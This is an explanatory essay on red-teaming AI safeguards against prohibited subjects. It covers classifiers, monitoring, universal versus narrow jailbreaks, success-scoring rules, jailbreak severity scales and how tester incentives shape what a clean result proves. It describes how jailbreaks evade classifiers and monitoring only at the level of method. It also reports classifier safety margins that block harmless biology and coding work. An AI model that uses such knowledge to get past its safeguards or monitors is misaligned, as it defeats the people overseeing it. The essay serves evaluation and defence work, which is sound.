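# Red-teaming an AI model's safeguards on prohibited subjects, and what a clean result proves

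## What safeguard red teaming tests

Companies that build large AI models block them from giving certain kinds of help, such as instructions for making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Any measure that does this is called a safeguard. In safeguard red teaming, a group of people called the red team, sometimes aided by software, tries to get the prohibited help anyway so that the developer can measure or fix the safeguards' failures. Most of this testing happens before a model's release, but it sometimes continues for as long as the model is on sale. The result is clean if the red team finishes without a success, as the test defines success. Developers cite clean results when they explain why a model is fit for release.

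Suppose a tester receives a model a few weeks before its release, with a list of questions it must not answer. She spends forty hours trying rewordings, long conversations and unusual formats, and gets only refusals. Real programmes set a similar task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) invited vetted specialists to find one prompt that would get the model to answer all five of the programme's biology safety questions, starting from a fresh conversation and without triggering moderation. It offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing and doubled the reward.

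The file of refusals has several possible explanations. The safeguards may be strong, or the model may not know the answers. The tester may know biology well but be bad at prompting. The refusals may also have come from a filter that the developer will replace with a cheaper one before launch. To tell these explanations apart, one has to know what kept the tester from getting an answer.

### The layers between a request and an answer

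One safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. Another is the use of classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that read the request, the answer or both, and block what they classify as prohibited. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built its classifiers. Staff wrote down which uses were prohibited, which were permitted but close to prohibited, and which were clearly fine. They generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers to block the prohibited ones and allow the rest.

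Account measures apply to users rather than text. A developer can ban a user, or it can vet an organisation whose legitimate work requires blocked material and exempt it from some of the blocking. In the last layer, slower and more powerful classifiers search past conversations for methods that got past the live classifiers. They cannot take back an answer already given, but they can alert the developer to the leak. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for working jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.

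The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several developers, published *Principles for safeguard evaluation* in early 2025. It sorts safeguards by function: some stop people who already have access from misusing the model, some deny access, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time. AISI accepts evidence from red teaming all the safeguards together or one alone. Both kinds of test are useful, but they support different claims, so readers need to know which safeguards were active to understand what a result shows.

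If testers worked with bans suspended and still got nothing, the public system should be at least as hard to break, so the clean result understates its strength. It is more worrying if the tested system was stronger than the public one. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) cites large red-teaming exercises on earlier classifiers but warns that the production versions are smaller and have a lower target for wrongly blocked requests, so they may be less robust than those exercises imply. The model behind the classifiers can also change. Anthropic ran its pre-launch bounty with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and later moved to Claude Opus 4. OpenAI has trained its GPT-6 Astra model to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high risk, so a tester on a fresh account and a flagged customer may face different safeguards in the same product.

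Monitoring is the awkward layer to include in a test because it acts after the tester has her answer. OpenAI's bounty rules include part of it, since a prompt that elicits all five answers but triggers moderation does not qualify. Anthropic planned to run its monitoring classifiers on the bounty traffic and check whether they flagged the people who succeeded in jailbreaking the model. This would measure the monitoring separately, without changing the count of successful jailbreaks.

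### Whether the system will help, and whether the model could

A safeguard test measures whether the system will help with a prohibited request, while a capability test measures whether the model could help if it had no safeguards. Refusals make a capability test less accurate, because a model that declines a chemistry question gets no credit for it even if it could have answered correctly.

In May 2024 AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, published an update with results from both kinds of test on five publicly available models. To test capability in biology and chemistry, it used over 600 private questions written by experts, and most of the models did about as well as people with PhD-level training. To test safeguards, it asked the models harmful questions, first plainly and then with a basic attack. Each model had its own attack, which AISI tuned on a small set of questions and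 scored on others. To check whether the attack had made the models worse at the subject, AISI also gave them harmless questions on neighbouring topics before and after it, and their accuracy did not fall substantially.

That last check is easy to leave out, but it can change how a successful jailbreak should be interpreted. In a 2026 post about its newer classifiers, Anthropic reported that some jailbreaks cut a model's score on a hard science benchmark from 74% to as low as 32%. Someone who gets past the safeguards this way receives much less competent help. However, the drop varied by method, so developers cannot rely on it as a layer of defence.

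A refusal is evidence about a model's safeguards only if the model could otherwise have given a harmful answer. If the model in the opening example knew nothing about the forbidden subject, forty hours of refusals would be no evidence that its safeguards worked. Testers usually check for this by comparing the model with a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards. Anthropic did so in an automated test of its 2025 classifiers. The company applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, about 10,000 prompts in all, after removing techniques that made a question too convoluted for even the helpful-only model to answer. Those prompts could not have produced harmful answers even if the classifiers had missed them, so including them would have made the block rate less informative. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of the remaining prompts.

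The same reasoning applies to judging how serious a successful jailbreak is. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks. It gives the lowest rating to any jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools, regardless of its other features. The worked example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. Tricking a model into finding it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been dangerous, but doing so now gives an attacker nothing new because every scanner already detects it.

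Capability results also decide which models need strong safeguards. Anthropic requires stronger protections for a model that could "significantly assist" people with a basic science background in obtaining, producing or deploying biological and similar weapons. In May 2025 the company had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule it out, so it switched on the protections as a precaution. This seems the right default, because capability tests can underestimate a model. AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes raising one leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points just by giving it better tools and instructions.

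### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak gets a model to answer one or a few prohibited requests, while a universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most or all requests in a prohibited subject. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), written about a model with unusually strict cyber safeguards, adds a milder category, the "minor" jailbreak. Classifiers often block some harmless requests on purpose, as a margin of safety, and a minor jailbreak gets the model to answer some of those requests but no dangerous ones.

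Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because they think causing serious harm would take many answers. Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists, including people from Deloitte and SecureBio, and concluded that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The work is failure-prone and new problems keep turning up, so a jailbreak that yields one answer and then stops working is of little use. For the same reason, Anthropic does not design its strongest protections to withhold single, commonly available facts. Its example is the chemical formula of sarin, although the classifiers often block that too.

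Anthropic acknowledges that the argument assumes attackers need continued help from the model. Someone might instead get a good plan out of it in a short time and carry it out over the following months without further help. The company could not say how likely that was, and provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. A related difficulty is that, by Anthropic's own description of the threat, these projects often have one or more bottleneck steps. Someone stuck at only one step may need only a narrow jailbreak that covers it.

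The case for concentrating on universal jailbreaks looks even weaker in cybersecurity, where one previously unknown flaw in widely used software can be enough for a serious attack. Anthropic's draft scale lets assessors raise a rating for such an output even when the method is narrow or unreliable. A test that looks only for universal jailbreaks fits slow, many-step threats fairly well, but it can come out clean without having examined the quick ones.

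### From crowdworkers to release tests

The early published studies were not designed with this threat in mind. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 American crowdworkers and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversations on subjects they chose. The resulting 38,961 attacks covered models of three sizes, with and without safety measures. Much of what the crowdworkers elicited was offensive language, insults and advice on unethical but non-violent conduct. On average, they rated about 35% of their attacks as successful.

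Two of Ganguli and colleagues' findings still matter for interpreting a test. In their earlier work with fixed lists of prompts, instructing a model to be helpful, honest and harmless reduced toxic output considerably, but the same instruction made no discernible difference against people who could respond to what the model had just written. The researchers suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial. They also found that about 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks, and they did not know whether those who asked about bombs or drugs had the expertise to judge the replies.

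By AISI's May 2024 update, refusal training was standard. Most models refused most harmful questions when asked directly, although one complied with up to 28% of AISI's private set. Under basic attacks, however, every model complied at least once in five attempts on almost every question, and AISI described all the tested models as highly vulnerable. AISI has since found universal jailbreaks in every system it has examined, though finding them now takes far longer for some systems.

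After 2024, the main changes were to the classifiers and to the standard that developers set themselves for release. Anthropic's rules for its stronger protections call for red teaming to show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to extract seriously dangerous information consistently. The company says that when it made this commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. Its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The second generation uses the model's own internal activity to screen every exchange with little compute, then passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier that evaluates the question and answer together.

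### One success and none

If one tester gets a detailed answer to a prohibited question, then that version of the system could be made to give one on that day, however many other attempts failed. A clean result, in which no tester succeeds, only limits how common failures can be, or how easy they are to find, for people like the testers using the same methods. How tight that limit is numerically depends on what counts as an attempt.

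The models in the crowdworker study were trained partly on computer code, yet the researchers saw no attacks on their ability to write programs, so there were no successes in that category. Anthropic's own staff, probing the same models informally, found kinds of attack that worked but were missing from the study's 38,961 examples. More testing helps, but only with failures that testers can find in the time they have. If a jailbreak takes an expert 200 hours to find, a test in which nobody spends more than 20 hours will probably miss it, and adding more testers at 20 hours each may not help much.

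A low rate of vulnerabilities per attempt can also mislead, because an attacker needs only one method that works and can pass it to others, who then don't have to discover it themselves. Anthropic's red team made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours against the second-generation classifiers and found one high-risk vulnerability.

Developers tend to concede that a clean red-teaming result does not rule out a later jailbreak. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, but that somebody would probably find one eventually. AISI stated in its 2024 update that its work gave no assurance that any model was "safe" or "unsafe".

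Anthropic's post on the second-generation classifiers says that no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind the post, makes the narrower claim that nobody found one "capable of consistently extracting highly detailed answers to all target CBRN queries" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). That claim would still be true if a method drew out detailed answers to all but one of those queries.

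## Defining the prohibited subject and what counts as a success

Whether safeguards have failed depends on what the developer said they had to achieve, even if a method gets detailed answers to nine out of ten prohibited questions. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* makes stating these requirements the first of five steps.

### What the safeguards must achieve, and against whom

The developer first writes down its safeguard requirements, which AISI suggests adapting from existing policies. If a usage policy forbids people to use the model for malicious cyberattacks, for example, the matching requirement is that the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. The developer should also state which threat actors it has in mind and its assumptions.

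Second, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. Third, it collects evidence that they are sufficient, from red teaming, fixed sets of prompts or automated attacks, and has outsiders gather some of that evidence or assess it. Fourth, because new jailbreaks keep appearing, it plans how to repeat the tests. Last, it decides whether the evidence and the plan show that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them. AISI would like developers to share this justification with outside reviewers and to publish a version, redacted if necessary. Anthropic's 2025 report on its stronger safeguards follows nearly the same order, from the standard and the threat model to the plan, the evidence and a judgment on whether the safeguards are sufficient.

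The rewording in the first step matters because a user who gets help with a cyberattack is at fault under a usage policy, whereas the same event counts as a failure of the safeguards under the requirement.

A red team might make 500 attempts and get three detailed answers, all through one professional who spent a month trying. If the requirement is that nobody can get a prohibited answer, the safeguards failed in 0.6% of attempts. If the requirement is that people with basic science training and no jailbreaking experience cannot get sustained help, the developer can report zero failures from the same transcripts, assuming the professional's method does not spread. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who sees only "0 of 500" will probably assume the stricter requirement.

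Measures of effort also depend on how success is defined. In AISI's later example of a safety case (a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level), a hypothetical developer estimates how much work it takes to evade the safeguards. Nobody can measure that work without deciding when the attacker has succeeded.

### Writing the test requests

Subject experts are the obvious people to turn the requirement into a set of concrete requests. They start from the kind of person the requirement describes and the project he might attempt, divide the project into stages, and work out where someone with his training would get stuck. Requests for help at those points go into the set. The experts also collect a helpful-only model's answers to compare with the guarded model's.

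A large public example is Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,010 prompts that experts wrote about weapons, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activities. A panel of AI models grades each response against a rubric specific to the prompt. Each prompt also has a harmless counterpart, so the benchmark counts unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

A set of test requests can cover too few routes to serious harm. There is usually more than one, and if all the requests follow the same route, refusals are no evidence about the others. Developers may also train on requests that have been public for a while, deliberately or not, so Scale AI keeps about half of its prompts private.

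Another mistake is to choose requests that are alarming only on the surface. A classifier can easily catch a question with the word "bomb" in it, so if every request in the set sounds sinister, the safeguards will look better than they are. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and much ordinary research could serve as cover. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

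Requests whose answers are freely available elsewhere distort the result in both directions. Refusing one prevents nothing, and answering one counts as a success for the tester even though it would give an attacker nothing new. Experts can check each request against textbooks, search engines and other models before including it. They have to repeat the check periodically because other models improve.

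### Scoring the answers

The crudest scoring rule counts any response except a refusal as a success. It is easy to apply because a simple program can search for refusal phrases. But many jailbroken answers are vague or incoherent, and the tester gets credit for those too.

A stricter rule requires a correct and detailed answer, so the grader has to know the subject. *JADES* (2025) describes a way to automate some of the grading. The software splits a question into weighted sub-questions and finds the sentences in the response that best address each one. An AI judge scores each sub-answer on five levels from 0 to 1, and the software combines the scores by weight. The researchers also found that jailbroken responses can contain subtle errors in otherwise plausible instructions. A grader without expertise could easily miss these errors.

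The developer can also set the threshold for success as a share of the detail that an unguarded model gives. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses a fairly similar threshold. 0DIN runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks and accepts a submission if the response scores at least 70% against a weighted list of indicators for its subject. For one biological agent, the indicators are process steps and numerical settings. The scoring detects whether such content is present, so a response with the wrong numbers could presumably still pass.

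Other tests count a jailbreak as a success only if it works across a set of questions. In Anthropic's 2025 bounty, one jailbreak had to work on all ten questions to win the prize, according to BGR's *Anthropic Dares You To Try To Jailbreak Claude AI*. The research nonprofit FAR.AI used a lower threshold in July 2026. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) defines a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and none on Claude Fable 5. Requiring success on every request could only have lowered the Grok 4.5 count, while a looser definition might have raised the Fable 5 count above zero.

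A hypothetical test illustrates how much these rules can differ. A tester asks a guarded model ten questions, using the same jailbreak each time, and an expert compares each answer with the helpful-only model's.

| Question | Guarded model's answer | Share of the unguarded detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal | 0% |
| 2 | Refusal | 0% |
| 3 | General remarks, nothing specific | 0% |
| 4 | Correct, but only a textbook outline | 10% |
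| 5 | Correct, slightly fuller outline | 20% |
| 6 | Correct, but without the difficult steps | 35% |
| 7 | Long and specific, with an error that ruins the rest | 75% |
| 8 | Correct and detailed, but brief | 60% |
| 9 | Correct and detailed | 80% |
| 10 | Correct and detailed | 90% |

Eight of the ten answers are not refusals. Three are correct and detailed (8, 9 and 10). Three reach 70% of the unguarded detail (7, 9 and 10). This last group includes answer 7, which is long but wrong, and leaves out answer 8 because it is brief, though correct. The verdict also depends on how many successes it takes to fail the test.

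| What counts as a success | Successes | One success is enough to fail | More than three quarters needed | All ten needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any non-refusal | 8 | Failed | Failed | Clean |
| Correct and detailed answer | 3 | Failed | Clean | Clean |
| At least 70% of the unguarded detail | 3 | Failed | Clean | Clean |

If the developer instead averages the shares over the whole set, the figure is 37%, well below the 70% mark, and the test is clean again. Five of the nine combinations in the table give a clean result, so a developer that chose its rule after reading the answers could easily find a favourable one.

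The choice should follow from the stated requirement. If questions 1 and 2 concern the steps at which most such projects fail, the two refusals matter a good deal and the clean result under the all-ten rule is informative. If anyone could look up those two answers in a library, the result tells us very little. A beginner might waste months on the error in answer 7, while an expert might spot and correct it in a minute. Whether to count the answer therefore depends on the threat actor that the developer named at the start.

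### Cyber, where attack and defence need the same help

All of this assumes experts can agree on which requests are prohibited. In cybersecurity they often cannot, because an attacker looking for a flaw to exploit and a defender looking for one to fix may ask the same question. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that what counts as an advanced capability today may later become common defensive practice.

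Anthropic's published scheme divides requests to Fable 5 on the subject into four categories. In the table, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and penetration testing is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing or debugging malware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
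| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

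Anthropic admits that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software. It blocks these techniques anyway because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do. In the high-risk category, whether work is legitimate or criminal depends on who is asking and under what authority, which a classifier usually cannot establish from the text.

Searching for flaws appears in two of the categories, depending on what other companies' models can do. The same request may be in the high-risk category in June and the low-risk one by December, after a competitor releases a new model. A tester who gets help with that request would have succeeded in June but arguably not in December.

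Some things that people call jailbreaks fall outside these categories. Anthropic's cyber classifiers do not cover cheating in games, solving captchas, or fraud without a cyber element, although separate classifiers block some of what they leave out. Anthropic also does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, which the company publishes itself.

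### The safety margin and its price

Anthropic has its classifiers block some harmless requests on purpose, and it calls these requests the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so more jailbreaks should turn out to be minor.

When classifiers have a margin, a tester can succeed either by getting something they should have blocked or by getting something harmful. The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 was partly about which of these had happened. A larger margin makes the first kind of success easier and the second harder, so a developer that reports "no successful jailbreaks" should say which kind it means.

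A safety margin around the prohibited subject also blocks harmless requests. When Fable 5 came out, Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew the safeguards would block some benign requests at first. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. On 7 August 2026 it announced a retrained classifier that had cut these diversions by about 85% in its own tests. Everyday questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

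The 85% figure is the reduction in the number of biology queries the system diverts. It is not the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the classifiers still block. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research requests, but the system with the new boundary is different from the one testers attacked before launch.

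In cybersecurity, the boundary moved the other way. After the June dispute, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would interrupt routine coding and debugging more often. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes running into the classifiers while using Fable 5 to look for published research on jailbreaks.

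A model that refuses nearly everything can produce a clean result, so any clean result should appear alongside how often the model refuses harmless requests. Scale AI therefore scores each model separately on harmful answers and on refusals of harmless requests, and a good model has to do well on both.

### Grading the successes

A plain count of successes gives a trivial leak the same weight as a dangerous one. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale is an attempt to separate them. It runs from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

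Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The top score is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker then has to supply the judgment himself.
- **Breadth** is how many distinct targets or tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
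- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks.

If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it because nobody can fix the weakness soon, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from the ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a database attack that common tutorials already teach is CJS-0.

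A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on discoverability. Findings from a developer's own red team therefore tend to get lower ratings than the same techniques posted on a forum. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it is less helpful for judging a release test, where the question is whether someone else could find the technique too.

The scale also depends on the date. In the Log4Shell example, the same output was no longer rated severe once other tools could match it. This is right for measuring what an attacker gains, but it means a developer could truthfully report fewer severe jailbreaks next year without having improved its safeguards, because other companies' models had caught up. If all developers measure themselves against one another, a single badly guarded model lowers the severity ratings for everyone's jailbreaks.

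### Who should do the grading

A developer that both writes the scale and assigns the scores can keep its failures from being counted. The obvious way is to score capability gain as zero, which ends the assessment. The rule against lowering a calculated level doesn't help if the score used to calculate it was too low.

Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors rating the flaws in their own products. It would prefer that an independent body manage the scale, such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The author discloses that he is a founding member of that project. Representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also founding members, which makes the project less independent than it sounds. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* is blunter about Anthropic's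 motives, but agrees with the company that the jailbreak behind the June dispute was minor at most.

Anthropic replies that without a common standard, developers do not know which findings to fix first and governments do not know when to act. The safety margin strengthens this argument. If every request that slips past a classifier counts as a breach, the developer with the widest margin has the most requests that can slip past, and it could improve its record by blocking less. A standard therefore needs to discount minor findings to avoid penalizing caution. This is a good reason to have a scale, but a much weaker reason to let developers score their own jailbreaks.

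*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that two US government agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate it on four axes. Two of the axes, universality and how dangerous the unlocked content is, resemble axes in Anthropic's draft, and a third, diffusion, is close to Anthropic's discoverability. The fourth, depth, has no direct counterpart in that draft. It measures whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended task that the model carries out by itself.

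So far the industry has kept the work of rating jailbreaks to itself. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kumari, *Explained*), released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework for cyber. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework has four components much like Anthropic's, each scored from 0 to 3, and uses the same moving baseline. A zero for capability gain means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, and a three means the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

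Outside commentators have also focused on what such scores omit. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that limited jailbreaks in high-risk subjects are still dangerous, though its example is the disputed one from June. Resilient Cyber points to the history of CVSS, the 0-to-10 severity score for software flaws that Anthropic modelled its proposal on. For years, organisations used that score alone to decide what to fix first, though it didn't account for whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine was exposed. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing its repair deadlines on the score. A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way, because the same technique is far more dangerous against a model that can operate a company's production systems than against a customer service chatbot.

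## Choosing internal and external testers

Testers have to find a jailbreak before anyone can rate it, so the choice of testers matters. Developers draw on five kinds: their own staff, contractors, bounty programme participants, independent research groups and government institutes. The usual terms are roughly as follows, though they vary a good deal between programmes.

| | Company staff | Paid contractors | Bounty participants | Research groups | Government institutes |
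|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Full, including known weak points | Whatever the developer tells them | Public descriptions and the programme's rules | Public descriptions | Sometimes design documents and known flaws |
| Access | Any version, safeguards on or off, classifier decisions visible, no bans | Depends on the contract | Guarded version only; bans depend on the rules | Ordinary accounts with bans in force, unless the developer offers more | Sometimes unguarded versions, classifier scores and suspended bans |
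| Time | Months, over many versions | A fixed number of hours or weeks | As much as they care to spend | As much as their funding allows, often only after release | Weeks or months, sometimes continuing after release |
| Subject expertise | Depends on whom the company employs | The developer can hire for it | Mixed, unless the programme vets entrants | Strong in the group's own field | AI specialists alongside national security experts |
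| Pay | Salary, often with shares | Fee, sometimes with a bonus | Prize for success | Salary or grant | Public salary |
| Freedom to publish | Needs the employer's approval | Little, under most contracts | Limited by the programme's rules | Wide, unless the group signed it away for access | Partial |
| Who decides what happens to a finding | Developer | Developer | Developer | Group decides on publication, developer on the repair | Developer decides on the repair, institute may inform its government |

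The developer normally decides how to fix a jailbreak and whether to delay a release because of it, no matter who found it. A government can overrule that decision, as the US government did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Even then, the testers may not have much say. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the federal office that evaluates AI models had apparently tested Fable 5 days earlier, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the outcome.

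### Company staff

Staff can attack a classifier while engineers are still training it, when flaws are easy to fix, and attack the next version a day later. Staff also know what has changed recently. If a colleague loosened a threshold last week to reduce false refusals, a tester who knows this will start there, while an outsider might need days to notice any difference. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes sharing some of this knowledge with government testers. The company gave them its safeguard designs and a record of known vulnerabilities so that they could concentrate on promising areas.

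Clean results from a company's own staff deserve less weight than those from outsiders, though a jailbreak that staff find is as real as anyone else's. This is partly because employees with shares in the company gain when the product ships, which can bias even an honest tester. She has to decide whether to spend another week on a method that partly works, and whether a vague answer counts as a successful attack. If she wants the model to be released, she may drop the method and count the vague answer as a failure without noticing her bias.

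Colleagues also tend to share assumptions. If the people who wrote the prohibited requests believe a certain route to a weapon is impractical, the internal testers probably believe it too, and nobody tests for it.

The last problem is that the company builds its safeguards against methods its own staff already know. Suppose the internal team knows ten families of jailbreak, and engineers retrain the classifiers until all ten fail. A final round using the same ten will come out clean whether attackers have two other families or ninety. That round is a useful check that the repairs worked, but it doesn't show how well the system resists other methods.

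Anthropic's experience suggests that outsiders can find what staff have missed. Government testers developed a universal jailbreak that evaded the company's usual detection methods, and in response Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching that one jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't report how long its staff had looked for the same weakness, so the episode doesn't show how much better the outsiders were.

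### Contractors and bounty participants

A developer can hire contractors for the skills it lacks. It also decides how many hours to buy, so contractors who want more work may avoid being difficult. The same incentive could also push them to find problems, since it is hard to justify rehiring a firm that never finds any.

The prize in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, described earlier, gives participants a reason to succeed and no reason to want a clean result, but they also have to decide whether the attempt is worth their time. Suppose a specialist expects the search to take 200 hours and puts her chance of being the first to succeed at one in ten. Her expected earnings are $12.50 an hour with the original $25,000 reward and $25 an hour with the doubled reward. She might well stop after an afternoon. If many others make the same calculation, the programme can attract hundreds of entrants, run for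 months and end with a clean result without anyone having searched very hard.

Bounties bring in people a developer would never have thought to hire. Anthropic reports that its public programmes produce many varied findings, while specialist teams are better at finding complex flaws that require deep technical knowledge. The company presents the two as complementary, which seems right. A clean bounty is better evidence that the safeguards resist methods many people might stumble on than that they resist a method requiring a month of expert work.

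Few people are experts in both jailbreaking and the prohibited subject. A developer can put both kinds of expert on one team, or have jailbreaking specialists attempt the jailbreaks and subject experts grade the model's responses.

### Research groups, and how outsiders lose their independence

Independent research groups usually have the most freedom to publish and the least access. For example, FAR.AI's leaderboard compared developers, and xAI looked very bad. A group that works through ordinary accounts faces the same bans as an attacker, so its clean result covers more of the real system. But the group may have found nothing because it ran out of accounts.

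Outside groups can get better access by making an agreement with the developer, but this can weaken their independence. In *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, the AI Research Center argues that outside evaluators aren't automatically independent. It recommends disclosing who selected the evaluators, who pays them, what access they have, who controls publication and how the parties settle disagreements.

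The choice of testers matters because a developer can stop inviting the group that found the most flaws. Nobody outside the developer would know, and the remaining groups could still do honest work. The developer can also make the test too short for external testers to find jailbreaks that take longer to find.

Control over what testers publish may be the most serious of these. Suppose a developer invites four groups and keeps the right to approve their reports. One group finds a universal jailbreak, which the developer patches and keeps confidential. The other three publish clean reports. Every published sentence is true, but readers will believe that all the tests were clean when only three of the four were.

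Developers have good reasons to want some control over what testers publish. Publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has repaired it would help attackers, and some details may have to stay secret afterwards. But a developer can ask for a delay or remove technical details without being able to veto the finding that the safeguards failed. Readers should weigh a clean result from an outside group that has agreed to a veto much as they would weigh one from a contractor.

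### When a team's failure to break in means something

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes what a red team would need for its failures to count as evidence. The paper's hypothetical developer is worried about novices, meaning people with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. If testers are more skilled than these novices, at least as well equipped, and trying hard, they should need no more effort than a novice would to get past the safeguards. The time testers take is then a cautious estimate of the time a novice would need.

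The developer hires contractors for their record at evading safeguards, and adds a public bounty for variety. Testers need less subject knowledge because they can submit passages from the model's answers to a grading system, which scores how close each comes to what a model without safeguards would provide. A real novice gets no such feedback, and could lose weeks to a wrong answer that looked right. The safeguards are therefore easier to beat in the test than in real use, so the feedback makes the test overstate the risk, which is safer than understating it.

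Testers should have the same resources as a novice attacker, so they may use the internet, other AI models, research papers, social media, black markets and a cash budget. They should also know at least as much about the safeguards as the public will. If the developer plans to publish a description of the safeguards at launch, the testers need it beforehand.

Clymer and colleagues want testers to receive large payments for success, which includes evading the monitoring, as in OpenAI's bounty. Bounty participants earn money only for requests they get answered. Contractors receive a flat wage plus a bonus, and the developer drops those who perform much worse than the rest, since people get bored and stop looking for new methods. No tester should hold equity in the company or stand to gain much from the release.

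The remaining condition is that the developer must not train the safeguards on the testers' attempts, except through its ordinary patching. Patching is allowed because the live product in this example is also patched against newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours, so patching is part of the system being tested. Any further training would make the safeguards good at stopping these particular testers, but the next attacker may work quite differently.

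Constant account bans would leave testers little time to search for jailbreaks, so testers in the main test keep their accounts. They are told when they would have been banned, and time is added to their score for each ban. A second red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open another account. Experts estimate the cost of illegal methods, which testers can't use. Suppose a tester spends 30 hours on a jailbreak and would have been banned four times, and replacing an account takes ten hours. The adjusted figure is 70 hours, so leaving out the bans would understate the time needed to defeat the safeguards by more than half.

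Meeting all these conditions still leaves a gap, because the comparison is between one tester and one novice. A released model faces far more people, and a novice can copy a jailbreak from the most skilled of them. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and propose continuing to test after release, giving testers months to search, and letting them look for or buy jailbreaks that are already circulating. The conditions also help little if the developer is worried about a trained specialist or a well-funded group. In that case, the developer needs much better testers or a more modest claim.

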